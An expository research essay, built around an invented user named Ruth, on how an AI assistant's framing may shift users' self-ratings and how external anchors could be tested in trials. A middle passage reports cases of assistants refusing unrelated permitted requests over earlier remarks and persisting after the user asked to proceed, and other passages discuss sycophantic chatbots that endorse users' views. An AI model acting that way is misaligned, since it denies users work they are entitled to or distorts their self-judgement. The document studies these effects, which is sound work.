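# Testing whether external anchors keep users' self-assessments independent of an AI assistant

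## What an external anchor is meant to protect

Many people now talk to AI assistants about their own lives. To reply, an assistant has to describe how they are doing, and it dwells on some parts of what they said more than others. Someone who reads such descriptions for months may start to describe herself in the same terms, even if the assistant never gets a fact wrong. One proposed safeguard is an external anchor, a reference point about the user that comes from outside the conversation, stays outside it, and is available to her when she assesses herself. Examples include a rating she wrote and sealed last year, a friend's opinion, and the sleep log on a watch. Few studies have directly tested whether this safeguard works.

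### Ruth's evenings

Ruth, an invented user, runs the accounts team at a haulage firm and talks to an AI assistant about her day most evenings. On the last day of each month, she answers two questions on a scale from 0 to 10, one about how exhausted she is and one about how good she is at her job. Each answer is a self-report, meaning a person's answer to a question about their own state, traits, abilities, values or progress. The judgement behind the answer is her self-assessment, which can differ from what she reports. For example, Ruth may judge her exhaustion to be a 7 but write 5 because her manager might see the form.

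In March she stays late nine times, misses one deadline, closes the quarter's books without an error and tells her manager that the team needs another person. She tells the assistant all of it. Suppose the assistant asks what is draining her, remarks that many people would call this burnout, and comes back to the missed deadline. Or suppose it asks what she got through, calls March a busy spell, and comes back to the clean books. Both versions are accurate, and they differ only in framing: the assistant's choice of words, emphasis and interpretation when it talks about the user, with the facts held the same. ("Burnout" is a borderline word. A flat statement that Ruth has it could be false, which is why the careful assistant says only what many people would call it.)

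### How accurate talk can move a rating

To sum up March in one number, Ruth has to recall some of what happened and decide what it amounts to. An assistant can change how readily something comes to mind, which psychologists call its salience, just by asking about it.

Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, recorded women students answering two sets of questions, one probing for outgoing behaviour and the other for shyness. Listeners who heard only the answers then rated the speaker from 1 to 7, with 7 the most extroverted. The average rating was 5.47 for answers to the first set and 3.49 for answers to the second, though the same women had answered both. The women could answer both sets truthfully, because most people have been sociable at some times and standoffish at others, and a cooperative speaker supplies whichever kind of episode the question calls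 for. In a second experiment, the researchers told listeners that the questions had come out of a fishbowl at random, and those who heard the answers still drew conclusions from them.

Those were listeners' impressions, but other experiments of the period measured how the people answering saw themselves. People asked about introverted episodes came to see themselves as more introverted than people asked about extraverted ones, and the difference remained after they had talked with someone else. If the assistant asks Ruth every evening what drained her, by 31 March she will have many true stories about being drained.

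The name that an assistant gives to those stories can matter too, and the best evidence for this comes from a classroom. *Inform and do no harm* (Sandra, Segal and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 215 healthy young adults to a workshop on ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder), a workshop on sleep, or the ADHD workshop plus a short lesson on how expecting a disorder can make ordinary experiences look like symptoms. None had a psychiatric diagnosis or a high score on an ADHD questionnaire. In the group that took only the ADHD workshop, the share who gave at least 3 out of 5 to the statement "I believe I have ADHD" rose from 28% before the workshop to 58% straight afterwards, while the sleep group went from 29% to 27%. The extra lesson halved the rise. A week later, the share in the ADHD-only group was still 52%, although the group's overall symptom scores had not changed.

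So people can adopt a label for themselves without changing how they describe their daily experience. If the same holds for Ruth, her answer to "are you burned out?" is more open to influence than her answer about how often she woke up tired. But a workshop is a stronger influence than a passing remark. This one included a video by a well-known advocate and a writing exercise in which participants considered whether the symptoms fitted them.

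Praise bears more on Ruth's second rating, for competence. In *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) describes a case much like Ruth's talk with the manager. A user tells a chatbot about an uncomfortable conversation at work, and it replies that she was brave. The user now has an evaluation of her own conduct that she might never have reached alone. Osler adds that users treat a chatbot partly as another person and partly as an impartial instrument, which inclines them to defer to it. She argues from cases, without measurements, but her argument explains why a compliment from software might count for more than it should.

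An assistant may be able to change how users rate themselves without commenting on them at all. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, had 92 people rate themselves on 20 traits, chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o for nine minutes on average, and rate themselves again. GPT-4o also filled in the same scale. Among the 46 people who discussed personal topics, the distance between their ratings and the chatbot's fell from 4.19 to 3.83. Among those who discussed impersonal topics, such as the popularity of cats on the internet, the fall was smaller and could have been due to chance. Only 13 of 1,919 turns of conversation mentioned any of the traits. But everyone spoke to the same chatbot, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of its manner from the effect of spending nine minutes on one's own hopes and plans. Separating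 them would require an experiment that varies the assistant's manner and keeps the topic the same.

### How one description comes back

If an assistant has no memory, Monday's description enters Tuesday's conversation only if Ruth brings it up. Many assistants now store notes on earlier conversations and add them to the text from which the model writes its next reply. In its announcement of the feature, which Osler quotes, OpenAI promises that new conversations "build upon what it already knows about you".

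Suppose that on 4 March, after Ruth has one bad day, the assistant stores a note that she shows signs of burnout. A week later she asks for help with a spreadsheet, and the assistant gives it in short steps, "given the burnout". She replies that burnout is no joke. Because she has now used the word herself, the assistant records it in its next note as her description of herself. By the end of the month she has seen the word a dozen times. This can feel like a month of evidence, although every mention stems from that one bad day.

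*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) collects 118 public accounts of assistants and companion chatbots, many of which describe a system that used earlier exchanges to question or refuse a request. One assistant cited a user's earlier remark about poor sleep when it refused an unrelated technical request, and it kept treating the remark as relevant after the user asked it to proceed. Another user asked for one last image prompt. The assistant listed the images the user had tried that day, pointed out that several had also been "final" attempts, called this procrastination and declined. Yang searched specifically for such accounts, so the collection doesn't show how common they are. It also includes a programmer who had told the assistant at the outset not to write complete code and was delighted when it later refused to.

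Yang then tested six models under controlled conditions. A simulated executive spent ten rounds discussing the removal of a senior employee, then asked for an email or announcement that went against the discussion. The models wrote it in 197 of 270 runs. Five of the six also received the requests with no prior conversation, and wrote the text all 130 times. The tests took place within single conversations and measured only the models' behavior, so they are good evidence that conversation history changes how an assistant treats a person, but not that it changes how she sees herself.

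The evidence for that last step is mostly testimony. Eom and Renner (2026) interviewed 20 users of companion apps and general chatbots for *Interpersonalized Affordances*. One user said the chatbot could sometimes predict, from its memories, what was making the user anxious. Some described a gradual shift in how they saw themselves. Eom and Renner warn that such recollections cannot establish effects.

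### What can serve as an anchor

Ruth could use any of these when she fills in her form:

- her own ratings from before she began using the assistant, sealed so that nobody can revise them;
- a rating of her by a friend or colleague who has not seen hers;
- a sensor record, such as the hours of sleep that her watch logs;
- a record of events, such as the firm's own count of late evenings and missed deadlines.

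These anchors are useful because they come from sources other than the assistant, provided that its wording has not influenced them indirectly. None of them fully captures how Ruth is doing, since a watch does not measure exhaustion and a colleague sees her only at work.

The term is easily confused with the anchoring effect in psychology, which is close to the opposite. The anchoring effect is people's tendency to shift an estimate towards a number they have just seen, even an arbitrary one. If a form showed Ruth a random 8 before she rated her exhaustion, she might give a higher rating than she otherwise would have. An external anchor is supposed to carry information about her, and it is meant to help her resist somebody else's influence on her judgement. But it can also cause the anchoring effect, since Ruth might drift towards a friend's rating of 8 without thinking about what her friend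 saw. A rating close to the anchor is therefore weak evidence that she judged for herself.

### Random assignment and the size of an effect

Suppose Ruth rates her exhaustion at 5 in February and 7 in March. The assistant's talk of burnout may have raised her rating, or the end of the quarter may have. The conversations may even have made her more exhausted, in which case the higher rating is correct. Comparing her with users of a gentler assistant would not help much, because exhausted people may choose different assistants than other people do.

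Random assignment removes that difficulty. Researchers assign each user a framing by coin toss or the computer equivalent. Because the assignment doesn't depend on who is tired, tired people end up spread about evenly across large groups, as do people who differ in ways nobody thought to measure. Any difference between the groups at the end, beyond chance, is due to the framing. A control group goes through the same study without the thing being tested, which shows what would have happened anyway.

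The researchers then need a way to say how far apart the groups are. Imagine three users who heard "burnout" and rated their exhaustion at 4, 6 and 8, and three who heard "a busy spell" and answered 3, 5 and 7. The averages are 6 and 5. Whether one point is a lot depends on how much people differ anyway, and the usual measure of that is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a rating from its group's average. Here it is 2 in both groups. Cohen's d, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation:

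d = (6 − 5) / 2 = 0.5

By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 puts the average person in the first group above about 69% of the second. Because d has no units, researchers can use it to compare studies that used different scales. With six people, a difference of this size could easily be luck, and real trials need hundreds of people.

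### Why users cannot settle it by being asked

It would be much easier to ask Ruth whether the assistant has influenced her, but one problem is that people often do not notice. Of the 46 participants who discussed personal topics in the study by Li and colleagues, 33 said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves. In the experiments behind *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, most participants did not notice the influence on their opinions.

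Telling users what to watch for does not help them much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real quarrel of theirs with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Participants were randomly assigned to see one of three warning banners or, in the control group, no banner. One banner, which warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, lowered users' trust in the chatbot's morals (d = −0.18) and their sense of its objectivity (d = −0.11). Their belief that they had been in the right fell only slightly (d = −0.08), a difference that could be due to chance. The data are also compatible with a modest benefit, a reduction of up to 0.19 standard deviations, which would be less than half a point on Ruth's scale, with its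 standard deviation of 2. A user who says that she discounts the chatbot's flattery may therefore be reporting only a lower opinion of the chatbot.

Even a perfectly observant user could not tell whether an AI had changed her self-assessment, because she has lived only one version of the month. One person whom Eom and Renner interviewed had grown more confident since opening up to an AI, but could not say whether this came from its constant affirmation or from working through real problems. Similarly, Ruth knows what she wrote on 31 March after four weeks of "burnout", but she cannot know what she would have written after four weeks of "a busy spell".

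One user can't live through the same months under two opposite framings, but a trial can give each framing to different users in the same circumstances. It has to test whether, after months, their self-ratings end up closer together when they have an anchor to consult than when they have none.

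## Stating independence so that a trial can test it

We can use four variables to state independence as a claim that a trial could show to be false. Y is the self-report, here the number Ruth writes for exhaustion on 31 March. T is her true state, here how exhausted she really is. F is the framing, which is + if the assistant talked of burnout and − if it talked of a busy spell. A is 1 if she had an external anchor to consult when she filled in the form, and 0 if not.

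### The strict definition

Self-reports have independence if people in the same true state give the same self-report whatever framing they met. In symbols:

P(Y = y | T = t, F = +) = P(Y = y | T = t, F = −), for every rating y and every state t

P is a probability, and the vertical bar means "among people for whom". Among people whose exhaustion really is a 6, some will write 5 and others 7, because people misjudge themselves and have good and bad mornings. The definition allows for this and requires only that the mix of 5s, 6s and 7s be the same whether they heard "burnout" or "a busy spell". The claim that an anchor protects independence means that the two mixes match, or at least come closer to matching, when A = 1.

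Researchers in psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, call this property measurement invariance. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, stated it in this form and credited it to a 1989 paper by Mellenbergh. One concern behind it was that tests could be unfair. If a man and a woman of equal ability have different chances of reaching a given score, the score depends on something besides ability. Meredith was mostly thinking of groups defined by characteristics such as sex, age and ethnicity, but called their precise nature immaterial, so a trial can group users by the framing they saw.

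*A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (2024) states the same condition as a requirement that every causal path from the group to the answer run through the state. So the assistant may change what Ruth writes only by changing how exhausted she is.

Meredith also defined a weaker version, in which only the average and the spread of the answers have to match. The spread is needed because opposite effects can cancel out in the average. Suppose half the users who hear "burnout" accept the word and give a rating one point higher than they otherwise would, while the other half react against it and give a rating one point lower. The average stays the same although every rating has moved, and only the wider spread reveals the influence.

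A self-assessment can be independent of the assistant and still be inaccurate. A user who writes 5 every month, whatever her true state, satisfies the equation. So does a user who simply copies a friend's rating, provided the assistant hasn't influenced the friend. A trial therefore has to check both that self-reports don't follow the framing and that they rise and fall with the true state.

### Two numbers that a trial can calculate

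Nobody can sort users by T, because nobody can observe it directly. What researchers can do is compare the average ratings of groups that they formed at random. E[Y | F = +, A = a] stands for the average rating among users who met the + framing, with or without an anchor according to the value of a. The framing effect at each level of the anchor is then

E[Y | F = +, A = a] − E[Y | F = −, A = a]

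and the protection effect is the framing effect without the anchor (a = 0) minus the framing effect with it (a = 1).

Here are four invented averages for a trial of people like Ruth:

| | "Burnout" (F = +) | "A busy spell" (F = −) | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor (A = 0) | 6.4 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| Anchor (A = 1) | 5.9 | 5.5 | 0.4 |

The protection effect is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 points. With a standard deviation of 2, as in the earlier example, the framing effect falls from d = 0.6 to d = 0.2, so the anchor has removed two thirds of it. Researchers can ignore the remaining 0.4 points only if they fall below the smallest effect that matters, which has to be set before the trial.

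All four groups are necessary because a study in which every user hears "burnout" could not distinguish protection from a general lowering of ratings. In such a study, users with an anchor might average 5.9 and those without one 6.4. The anchor could have protected users from the assistant's framing, or it could have been a sealed rating from a quiet month last summer that lowered everyone's rating by half a point regardless of what the assistant said. In the second case, "busy spell" users with an anchor would have averaged 4.7, the framing effect would still be 1.2, and the protection effect would be zero.

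### Why a framing effect does not prove a loss of independence

The strict definition compares people in the same true state, T, while the framing effect compares whole groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike in T at the start, but it can't keep them alike for months if the framing itself affects T. For example, someone whose assistant tells her every morning that she slept well may feel better as a result, and someone who hears about burnout every evening may lie awake.

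If ratings are simply the true state plus a push from the framing plus random noise, the framing effect splits into two parts:

framing effect = difference in average true state + difference in ratings at the same true state

Only the second part is a loss of independence. Suppose that a month of "burnout" actually leaves users 0.5 points more exhausted than a month of "a busy spell". Then 0.5 of the 1.2 points in the table's first row is accurate reporting, and the other 0.7 is the assistant's influence on the report.

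In the row with the anchor, the averages differ by only 0.4. If the framing changed those users' exhaustion by the same half point, the averages should differ by 0.5, so the anchor has slightly overcorrected by keeping people from reporting part of a real change. A perfect anchor in this example would have a protection effect of 0.7, and one with a protection effect of 1.2 would be a bad anchor. Overcorrection is a real danger with a sealed rating from last year, which can lead a user to dismiss a genuine decline as easily as an imagined one.

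A framing effect of zero does not prove independence either. Hearing "burnout" might prompt people to rest, which lowers their exhaustion by half a point, and also lead them to rate their remaining exhaustion half a point higher. The group averages would then be equal even though the framing changed how people rated their exhaustion.

### Four ways for a rating to change

Suppose Ruth would have written 5 after a month of "a busy spell" but writes 7 after a month of "burnout". At least four different things could have happened to her, and a trial needs a way to tell them apart.

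Ruth may really be more exhausted. To find out, researchers need a comparison measure, which is a record of her state that they collect but don't show her, such as a colleague's rating or her sleep log. If this measure also differs between the two framing groups, part of the framing effect probably came from a real change in exhaustion. If it doesn't differ, that is some evidence against a real change, but the evidence is only as good as the measure. A watch, for example, could easily miss the kind of exhaustion Ruth has in mind.

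Another possibility is that Ruth now knows herself better, because she hadn't noticed how run down she was until the assistant listed her nine late evenings together. In that case 7 is the right answer and 5 would have been wrong. This still violates the equation, because her report changes with the framing even though her state is the same. Strict independence therefore rules out the assistant helping her see the truth as well as misleading her.

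Both framings convey the same facts, so if equally exhausted users average 7 under one and 5 under the other, at least one framing is producing inaccurate ratings. When an assistant improves self-knowledge, people who had underrated their exhaustion raise their ratings, people who had overrated it lower theirs, and the new ratings better predict outcomes such as who will take sick leave in April. An assistant that merely pushes users toward a rating will tend to move both groups in the same direction.

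The third possibility is a response shift, a change in what Ruth means by a 7. It needs a longer explanation, which follows below.

Finally, Ruth's rating may have changed even though her state, her self-knowledge and the meaning of the scale did not. She may honestly misjudge her month because she mostly remembers the drained evenings. Or she may privately think 5 but write 7, because after four weeks of such talk 7 seems to be the expected answer. Researchers can separate these explanations by varying who will see the form. If she writes 5 instead of 7 once she knows that nobody connected with the assistant will read it, her judgement never changed. Anchors are mainly supposed to prevent honest misjudgement, which is also the hardest explanation to demonstrate directly. The evidence for it comes largely from ruling out the others, and a later section covers the statistics for doing so.

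### When the scale changes instead of the person

The term "response shift" comes from education research. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) describes a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues of a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the programme than before, yet said in interviews that it had done them good. Howard's explanation was that they had learned what dogmatism looks like and now judged themselves by a stricter standard.

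Later researchers described three ways this can happen. In recalibration, the points on the scale come to mean something different to the person using it. Vanier and colleagues give the example of someone who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, then has the much worse pain of a kidney stone, and afterwards rates the same back pain at 3. Similarly, if the assistant describes severe burnout to Ruth in detail, her rating of her own tiredness may drop from 7 to 5, though one might expect so much talk of burnout to raise it. In reprioritisation, the parts of a judgement change in weight. An assistant that keeps returning to the missed deadline may teach Ruth that being good at her job is mostly about meeting deadlines. In reconceptualisation, the person redefines what they are rating, as when Ruth starts to count irritability as exhaustion.

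Vanier and colleagues define response shift with nearly the same equation as the one for independence, but apply it to change over time. A response shift occurs when the change in people's answers depends on something other than the change in their state. Sprangers, Sawatzky and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods*, add that the cause must be a change in what the evaluation means to the person. Answering to make a good impression is therefore not a response shift, although it also violates the equation.

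In a trial of framings, the two groups may no longer be using the same scale. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) compares this to measuring one group's outcomes in miles and the other's in kilometres. A difference in the averages would then be weak evidence of which group had travelled further.

One way to detect this is to have every user rate the same short descriptions of invented people on the same 0-to-10 scale. If the "burnout" group gives an overworked nurse a 5 and the "busy spell" group gives her a 7, the groups are using the numbers differently. Another is Howard's then-test, in which people at the end of the study rate how they were at the beginning, using their current standards. If Ruth wrote 5 in February and now says that February was a 7, her standard may have changed. But the then-test relies on memory, and an assistant that has spent a month retelling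 Ruth's life to her may also have altered her memory of February, which makes the test less reliable here than in most medical research.

Sprangers and colleagues conclude that no existing quantitative method can show unequivocally that its results come from a change in meaning, so researchers also have to ask people how they arrived at their answers. Schick-Makaroff, Davey and colleagues (2026), in *Response shifting*, reviewed 14 health studies that did this. Of 28 patients interviewed after a stem cell transplant, 15 had changed their idea of a good quality of life, and some explained that theirs was good for their age or considering what they had been through. All 14 studies inferred that response shifts had occurred, but all 14 were looking for them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers in 10 of the studies acknowledged other possible explanations, including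 faulty memory and the difficulty of putting such things into words.

### When interpretation is part of the state

Everything so far assumes that T stays the same however people describe it. That is plainly true of how many hours Ruth slept and mostly true of how exhausted she is, but much less clear for heartbreak. Part of being heartbroken is believing certain things, for instance that one's partner left because one wasn't good enough. Someone who stops believing this becomes less heartbroken, rather than just describing the same heartbreak differently. So for heartbreak it makes little sense to hold T fixed and vary the interpretation, because the interpretation is part of T.

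Values raise the same difficulty. In the transplant study, 16 of the 28 patients said that their priorities had changed, with family and friends now mattering more and work and money less. On a quality-of-life questionnaire, this is a response shift that makes scores hard to compare, but a values questionnaire is meant to record this change. Few people would say that these patients' values had stopped being their own because an illness had changed them.

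Some chatbots are designed to change users' interpretations. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, randomly assigned 254 adults to surveys alone or to surveys plus one conversation, typically about 20 minutes long, with a chatbot called *overit*. Its instructions required it to find at least one "core limiting belief" about the user or the breakup, explore the evidence for and against it, and then help the user form an alternative account. Seven days later, scores on a breakup distress questionnaire had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 in the control group (d = −0.70, where a negative value means less distress in the chatbot group). After about a month the difference was smaller (d = −0.26), largely because the control group had kept recovering.

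We cannot tell from the trial whether the chatbot users lost some independence, because every outcome was a self-report and the control group had no conversation at all. Each of the four explanations remains possible. The users may really have been less distressed. They may have understood something true. They reported sudden insights far more often than the control group, though a feeling of insight does not guarantee that the insight is correct. Spending twenty minutes on the worst of the breakup may have changed what they counted as severe distress. Or only their answers may have changed. The app showed chatbot users, but not the control group, their own distress score converted into a "breakup recovery score" out of 100, and Menzel and colleagues acknowledge that this may have anchored later answers. They also note that distress did not rise again in the one-month survey, which was taken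 outside the app and showed no score, so the score is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

Even if the relief was entirely real, there is a serious argument that something was lost. Before the conversation began, the developers had instructed the chatbot to find a limiting belief, whether or not the person's self-blame was deserved. One participant reported that it had traced their loneliness to a wall they had put up and suggested that they were sabotaging themselves. That may have been true, but the participant could not easily check it, and a chatbot with other instructions might have led them to a different story that felt just as heartfelt. If someone's account of why a relationship ended depends on a developer's instructions, it is hardly her own, however much better she feels. Under the strict definition, though, nothing is wrong if the framing changes the person's state and their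 report together.

A study of rewritten diaries seems to support this argument. In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people, nearly all graduate students, to write about something stressful, then had GPT-4o rewrite each text more constructively, still in the first person. Negative feelings fell by 0.61 on a five-point scale, but participants' sense that the text was their own fell by 1.93, and their sense that it was true to their current self fell by 1.29. One participant described the reaction as "Why are you trying to be me?" These figures are limited evidence, though, because the study had no control group and it is unsurprising that people feel less ownership of a text that something else has written.

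The opposing argument is that the users were upset and wanted relief, and a person whose distress has fallen should report less of it. A rating that stayed high would be inaccurate. The first interpretation of a breakup isn't more authentic just because it came first. "I will never find love again" is a guess made in a bad week, and friends, therapists and novels often change people's minds about such guesses. The participants in the diary study also used their own judgement about which suggestions to keep. One removed a promise to "commit" to something because it sounded too certain to say aloud, and another corrected a passage that the model had misinterpreted. A third found that the word "beneficial" gave her a new way to think about a past relationship, and kept it.

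This second argument seems right about the relief, but it does not refute the first. The belief that one sabotaged the relationship is separate from the relief, and it can be wrong because it is partly a claim about what happened. If opposite framings led similar people to opposite beliefs about similar breakups, that would be good evidence of lost independence, even if both groups felt better. Neither study used opposite framings.

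With values, there may be nothing comparable to be wrong about. If Ruth's assistant leads her to care less about her career, a trial can measure how far the framing moved her answer, but it can't show that the new answer is mistaken. Researchers could ask whether she stands by the answer after she learns how the assistant was instructed and hears the opposite case. That would be a useful test of whether she endorses the change, but not of independence as defined here. Other people and records provide at least a partial check on T for questions like Ruth's two, about exhaustion and competence, so a trial of anchors would do better to base its main claim on those and to report any framing effect on values separately, as influence.

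## Choosing an anchor the assistant cannot influence

A trial of anchors needs at least two outside records of each user: the anchor she sees when she fills in her self-assessment, and a comparison measure that the researchers keep from her. Both must contain real information about her, and the assistant must not be able to influence either. A record can easily meet only one of these conditions. An assistant can't influence a coin toss, but the result contains no information about the user. A friend who hears about her day every evening knows a lot about her, but she may have described much of it in words she got from the assistant.

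Reliability and correlation help in judging how much information a record contains. Reliability is how well a measurement repeats when nothing has changed, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Correlation is how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one, and it is negative if one falls as the other rises. Correlation ignores level, so ratings from a colleague who scores everybody two points too high can still correlate perfectly with the truth.

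### Sealed self-ratings

Ruth can make this anchor before she first opens the assistant. She answers the same questions she will later answer every month, preferably on several different days, because one day's answers might reflect an unusually bad day. She also writes down what a rating of 5 means to her. The researchers keep a dated copy that nobody can edit and show it to her whenever she fills in the form.

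A sealed rating works better for things that change slowly, such as competence or sociability, than for exhaustion, because people's ratings of how they feel drift a good deal within months. In *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, Topp, Heesen and colleagues (2020) gave patients with multiple sclerosis or psoriasis a standard health questionnaire at two interviews, three to six months apart. Individual changes in the mental health summary score had a standard deviation of 9.5 points for multiple sclerosis and 8.2 for psoriasis, compared with a standard deviation of about 12 between patients. On Ruth's scale, which has a standard deviation of 2, that would be a typical change of roughly 1.2 to 1.6 points with no AI involved. Doctors expected these patients' health to change, so Ruth's ratings might be steadier. Still, a one-point gap between her sealed and current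 ratings is not evidence that the assistant influenced her.

A questionnaire can be a poor anchor even if no assistant touches it. *PAUSE* (Ul Alam, 2026) describes a web self-check on AI habits that runs entirely in the user's browser, uses no language model and stores nothing. Ul Alam acknowledges having no evidence that the self-check is reliable or valid, and users would have to write down the result themselves to use it as a baseline.

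### Ratings by people who know the user

A colleague is a better judge of Ruth's competence than of her exhaustion. The psychologist Simine Vazire's self–other knowledge asymmetry model explains why. It predicts that people judge themselves better than others do on traits that are hard to see from outside, such as neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel low. It also predicts that others are the better judges of traits that are very good or very bad to have, such as intelligence, because people have so much at stake in judging those traits in themselves. Vazire points out in *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (National Humanities Center, 2010) that people's distorted views of themselves are not always flattering.

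*Who Knows What About a Person* (Vazire, 2010) tested the model using self-ratings from 165 people and ratings of each person by four friends and up to four strangers. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science about the results behind the model, Vazire reports that self-ratings of intelligence and looks had almost no relation to reality, since some people overrated themselves and others underrated themselves. People close to them often rated them higher than they rated themselves, but gave the highest ratings to those who really were smarter or better-looking. So if Ruth rates her competence a 6 and her colleague rates it an 8, the two-point gap may be ordinary kindness. A fall in the colleague's rating from 8 to 6 would be more informative.

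The advantage of outside observers also appears in studies that checked ratings against behaviour. *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (Vazire and Mehl, 2008) reviews several. In one, acquaintances' ratings had an average correlation of 0.44 with behaviour observed in a laboratory, compared with 0.28 for self-ratings. In a group management exercise, peer ratings correlated 0.84 with psychologists' ratings of performance, compared with 0.58 for self-ratings. Laboratory behaviour may be untypical, so Vazire and Mehl had people wear a small sound recorder in daily life for four days and compared the recordings with predictions. Close friends and relatives predicted the behaviour about as accurately as the people themselves. Accuracy varied between behaviours, and self-ratings often contained different information from the ratings by friends and relatives.

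One colleague is not enough, because colleagues have their own standards and see different parts of the job. Suppose any two colleagues' ratings of the same people correlate 0.3. The average of k colleagues then has a reliability of

k × 0.3 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.3)

which is 0.63 for four colleagues. This only works if they rate independently. Four people who settle on a number over lunch amount to something closer to one rater.

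### Sensor and event records

A watch can measure Ruth's sleep without relying on anyone's opinion of her, which makes it attractive as an anchor, but people's reports of their sleep agree surprisingly poorly with such devices. *Sleep disturbances and disorders in the memory clinic* (Lam, Kong and colleagues, 2025) compared self-reports with device measurements in 526 people aged 50 or over who had come to a Sydney clinic with worries about their memory. "Short" sleep means under six hours a night on average, and "long" means over nine.

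| | Reported short | Reported normal | Reported long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch: short | 28 | 14 | 3 |
| Watch: normal | 139 | 282 | 34 |
| Watch: long | 6 | 13 | 7 |

Of the 173 people who reported short sleep, the watch recorded short sleep for only 28. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two classifications agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, was 0.135. It was 0.373 for whether people slept unusually early or late. Memory problems may have made the reports less accurate, and the questionnaire and the watch did not cover exactly the same nights. But Lam and colleagues note that sleep questionnaires also agree poorly with objective measures in older people without cognitive impairment.

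The watch can also be wrong. It estimates sleep from stillness and darkness, so it can record lying awake as sleep. If a user reports worse sleep than her watch recorded, the assistant may have influenced her, but many people's reports and records disagree without any such influence. A trial can therefore look for a difference in that disagreement between randomly assigned groups.

Counts of events, such as Ruth's late evenings and missed deadlines, are easy to verify and work well for questions about what happened, but they are much weaker evidence of what she is like. A deadline can slip because a supplier sent the wrong invoice, and the number of late evenings depends on how many people the firm employs.

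### Performance tests

To measure an ability, researchers can set a task with right answers. Ruth might reconcile an invented ledger containing a known number of errors, without the assistant's help. Someone who doesn't know which framing she saw would mark it. She would need a different but equally hard ledger each time, or practice alone would raise her score. The researchers would have to check the test's reliability themselves by giving two versions to the same people a few days apart.

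Self-reports can mislead badly without such a check. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a Harvard University guide to survey methods, describes a comparison of eyesight in Slovakia and China. The Slovakians did substantially better on a standard eye chart, but the Chinese respondents rated their own sight higher on average. Tests are harder to sway than a colleague's opinion, but narrower. A ledger, for example, covers none of Ruth's work managing a team, which is part of what she means by being good at her job.

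### Anchoring vignettes

The Harvard guide mostly explains how to correct such self-ratings with anchoring vignettes when no eye chart exists. These short descriptions of invented people can also reveal a response shift, but they are not external anchors in the sense used here because they contain no information about Ruth.

King, Murray and colleagues (2004) introduced the method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. They asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election. Respondents then rated how much say five invented people had in getting clean drinking water, which all five lacked. These people ranged from Alison, whose candidate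 was about to win, to Moses, who couldn't vote and "suffers in silence". About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of Moses. When King and colleagues replaced each self-rating with its position among the same person's ratings of the invented people, the Mexican respondents ranked higher than the Chinese.

The calculation is simple enough to do by hand. With three vignettes there are seven possible positions: below the first, equal to it, between the first and second, and so on up to above the third. Here are invented ratings of exhaustion that Ruth might give after a month of each framing:

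| | After "burnout" | After "a busy spell" |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is tired by Friday | 3 | 1 |
| Ben is tired most evenings | 6 | 4 |
| Carla is too tired to cook or see friends | 9 | 8 |
| Ruth herself | 7 | 5 |

Ruth's ratings of herself differ by two points, but both fall between Ben and Carla, which is position 5 of 7. The framing has changed how she uses the numbers but not how she sees herself relative to other people.

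The correction depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means Ruth applies the same standard to herself as to Ben. Vignette equivalence means everyone understands the description of Ben the same way. Framing especially threatens response consistency, because the assistant talks about Ruth and never about Ben. If she becomes quicker to see exhaustion in herself but judges other people as before, her vignette ratings will stay the same and the correction will miss the change. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* tested both assumptions among older adults in eight countries in Africa and Asia. It found that both were violated between countries, though vignette equivalence held within some of them.

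Even within one country, people rank the same vignettes differently. In *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults*, Thune, Falk Erhag and colleagues (2026) gave about 3,000 Swedes aged 60 to 85 four descriptions of people whose health ranged from excellent to very poor. Only 55% ranked all four in the intended order. Women rated their own health better than comparable men did. A correction that used only the people who gave the intended ranking removed this difference, while a statistical model that included everyone reversed it. A trial should therefore choose its correction method in advance.

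The ratings are also unstable over several months. Topp and colleagues had their patients rate the same 16 vignettes in both interviews. Agreement between a patient's first and second ratings ranged from 0.11 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect, and was below 0.40 for nine vignettes. The two vignettes about energy were among the steadiest, at 0.55 and 0.51, which is mildly encouraging for a question about exhaustion. In *Testing the construct validity of a health transition question*, by contrast, patients' vignette ratings changed little over time. The changes for most of Topp and colleagues' vignettes had no consistent direction, so they would largely cancel out in a large group's average. Vignettes are therefore more useful for comparing hundreds of "burnout" users with hundreds of "busy spell" users than for correcting Ruth's rating.

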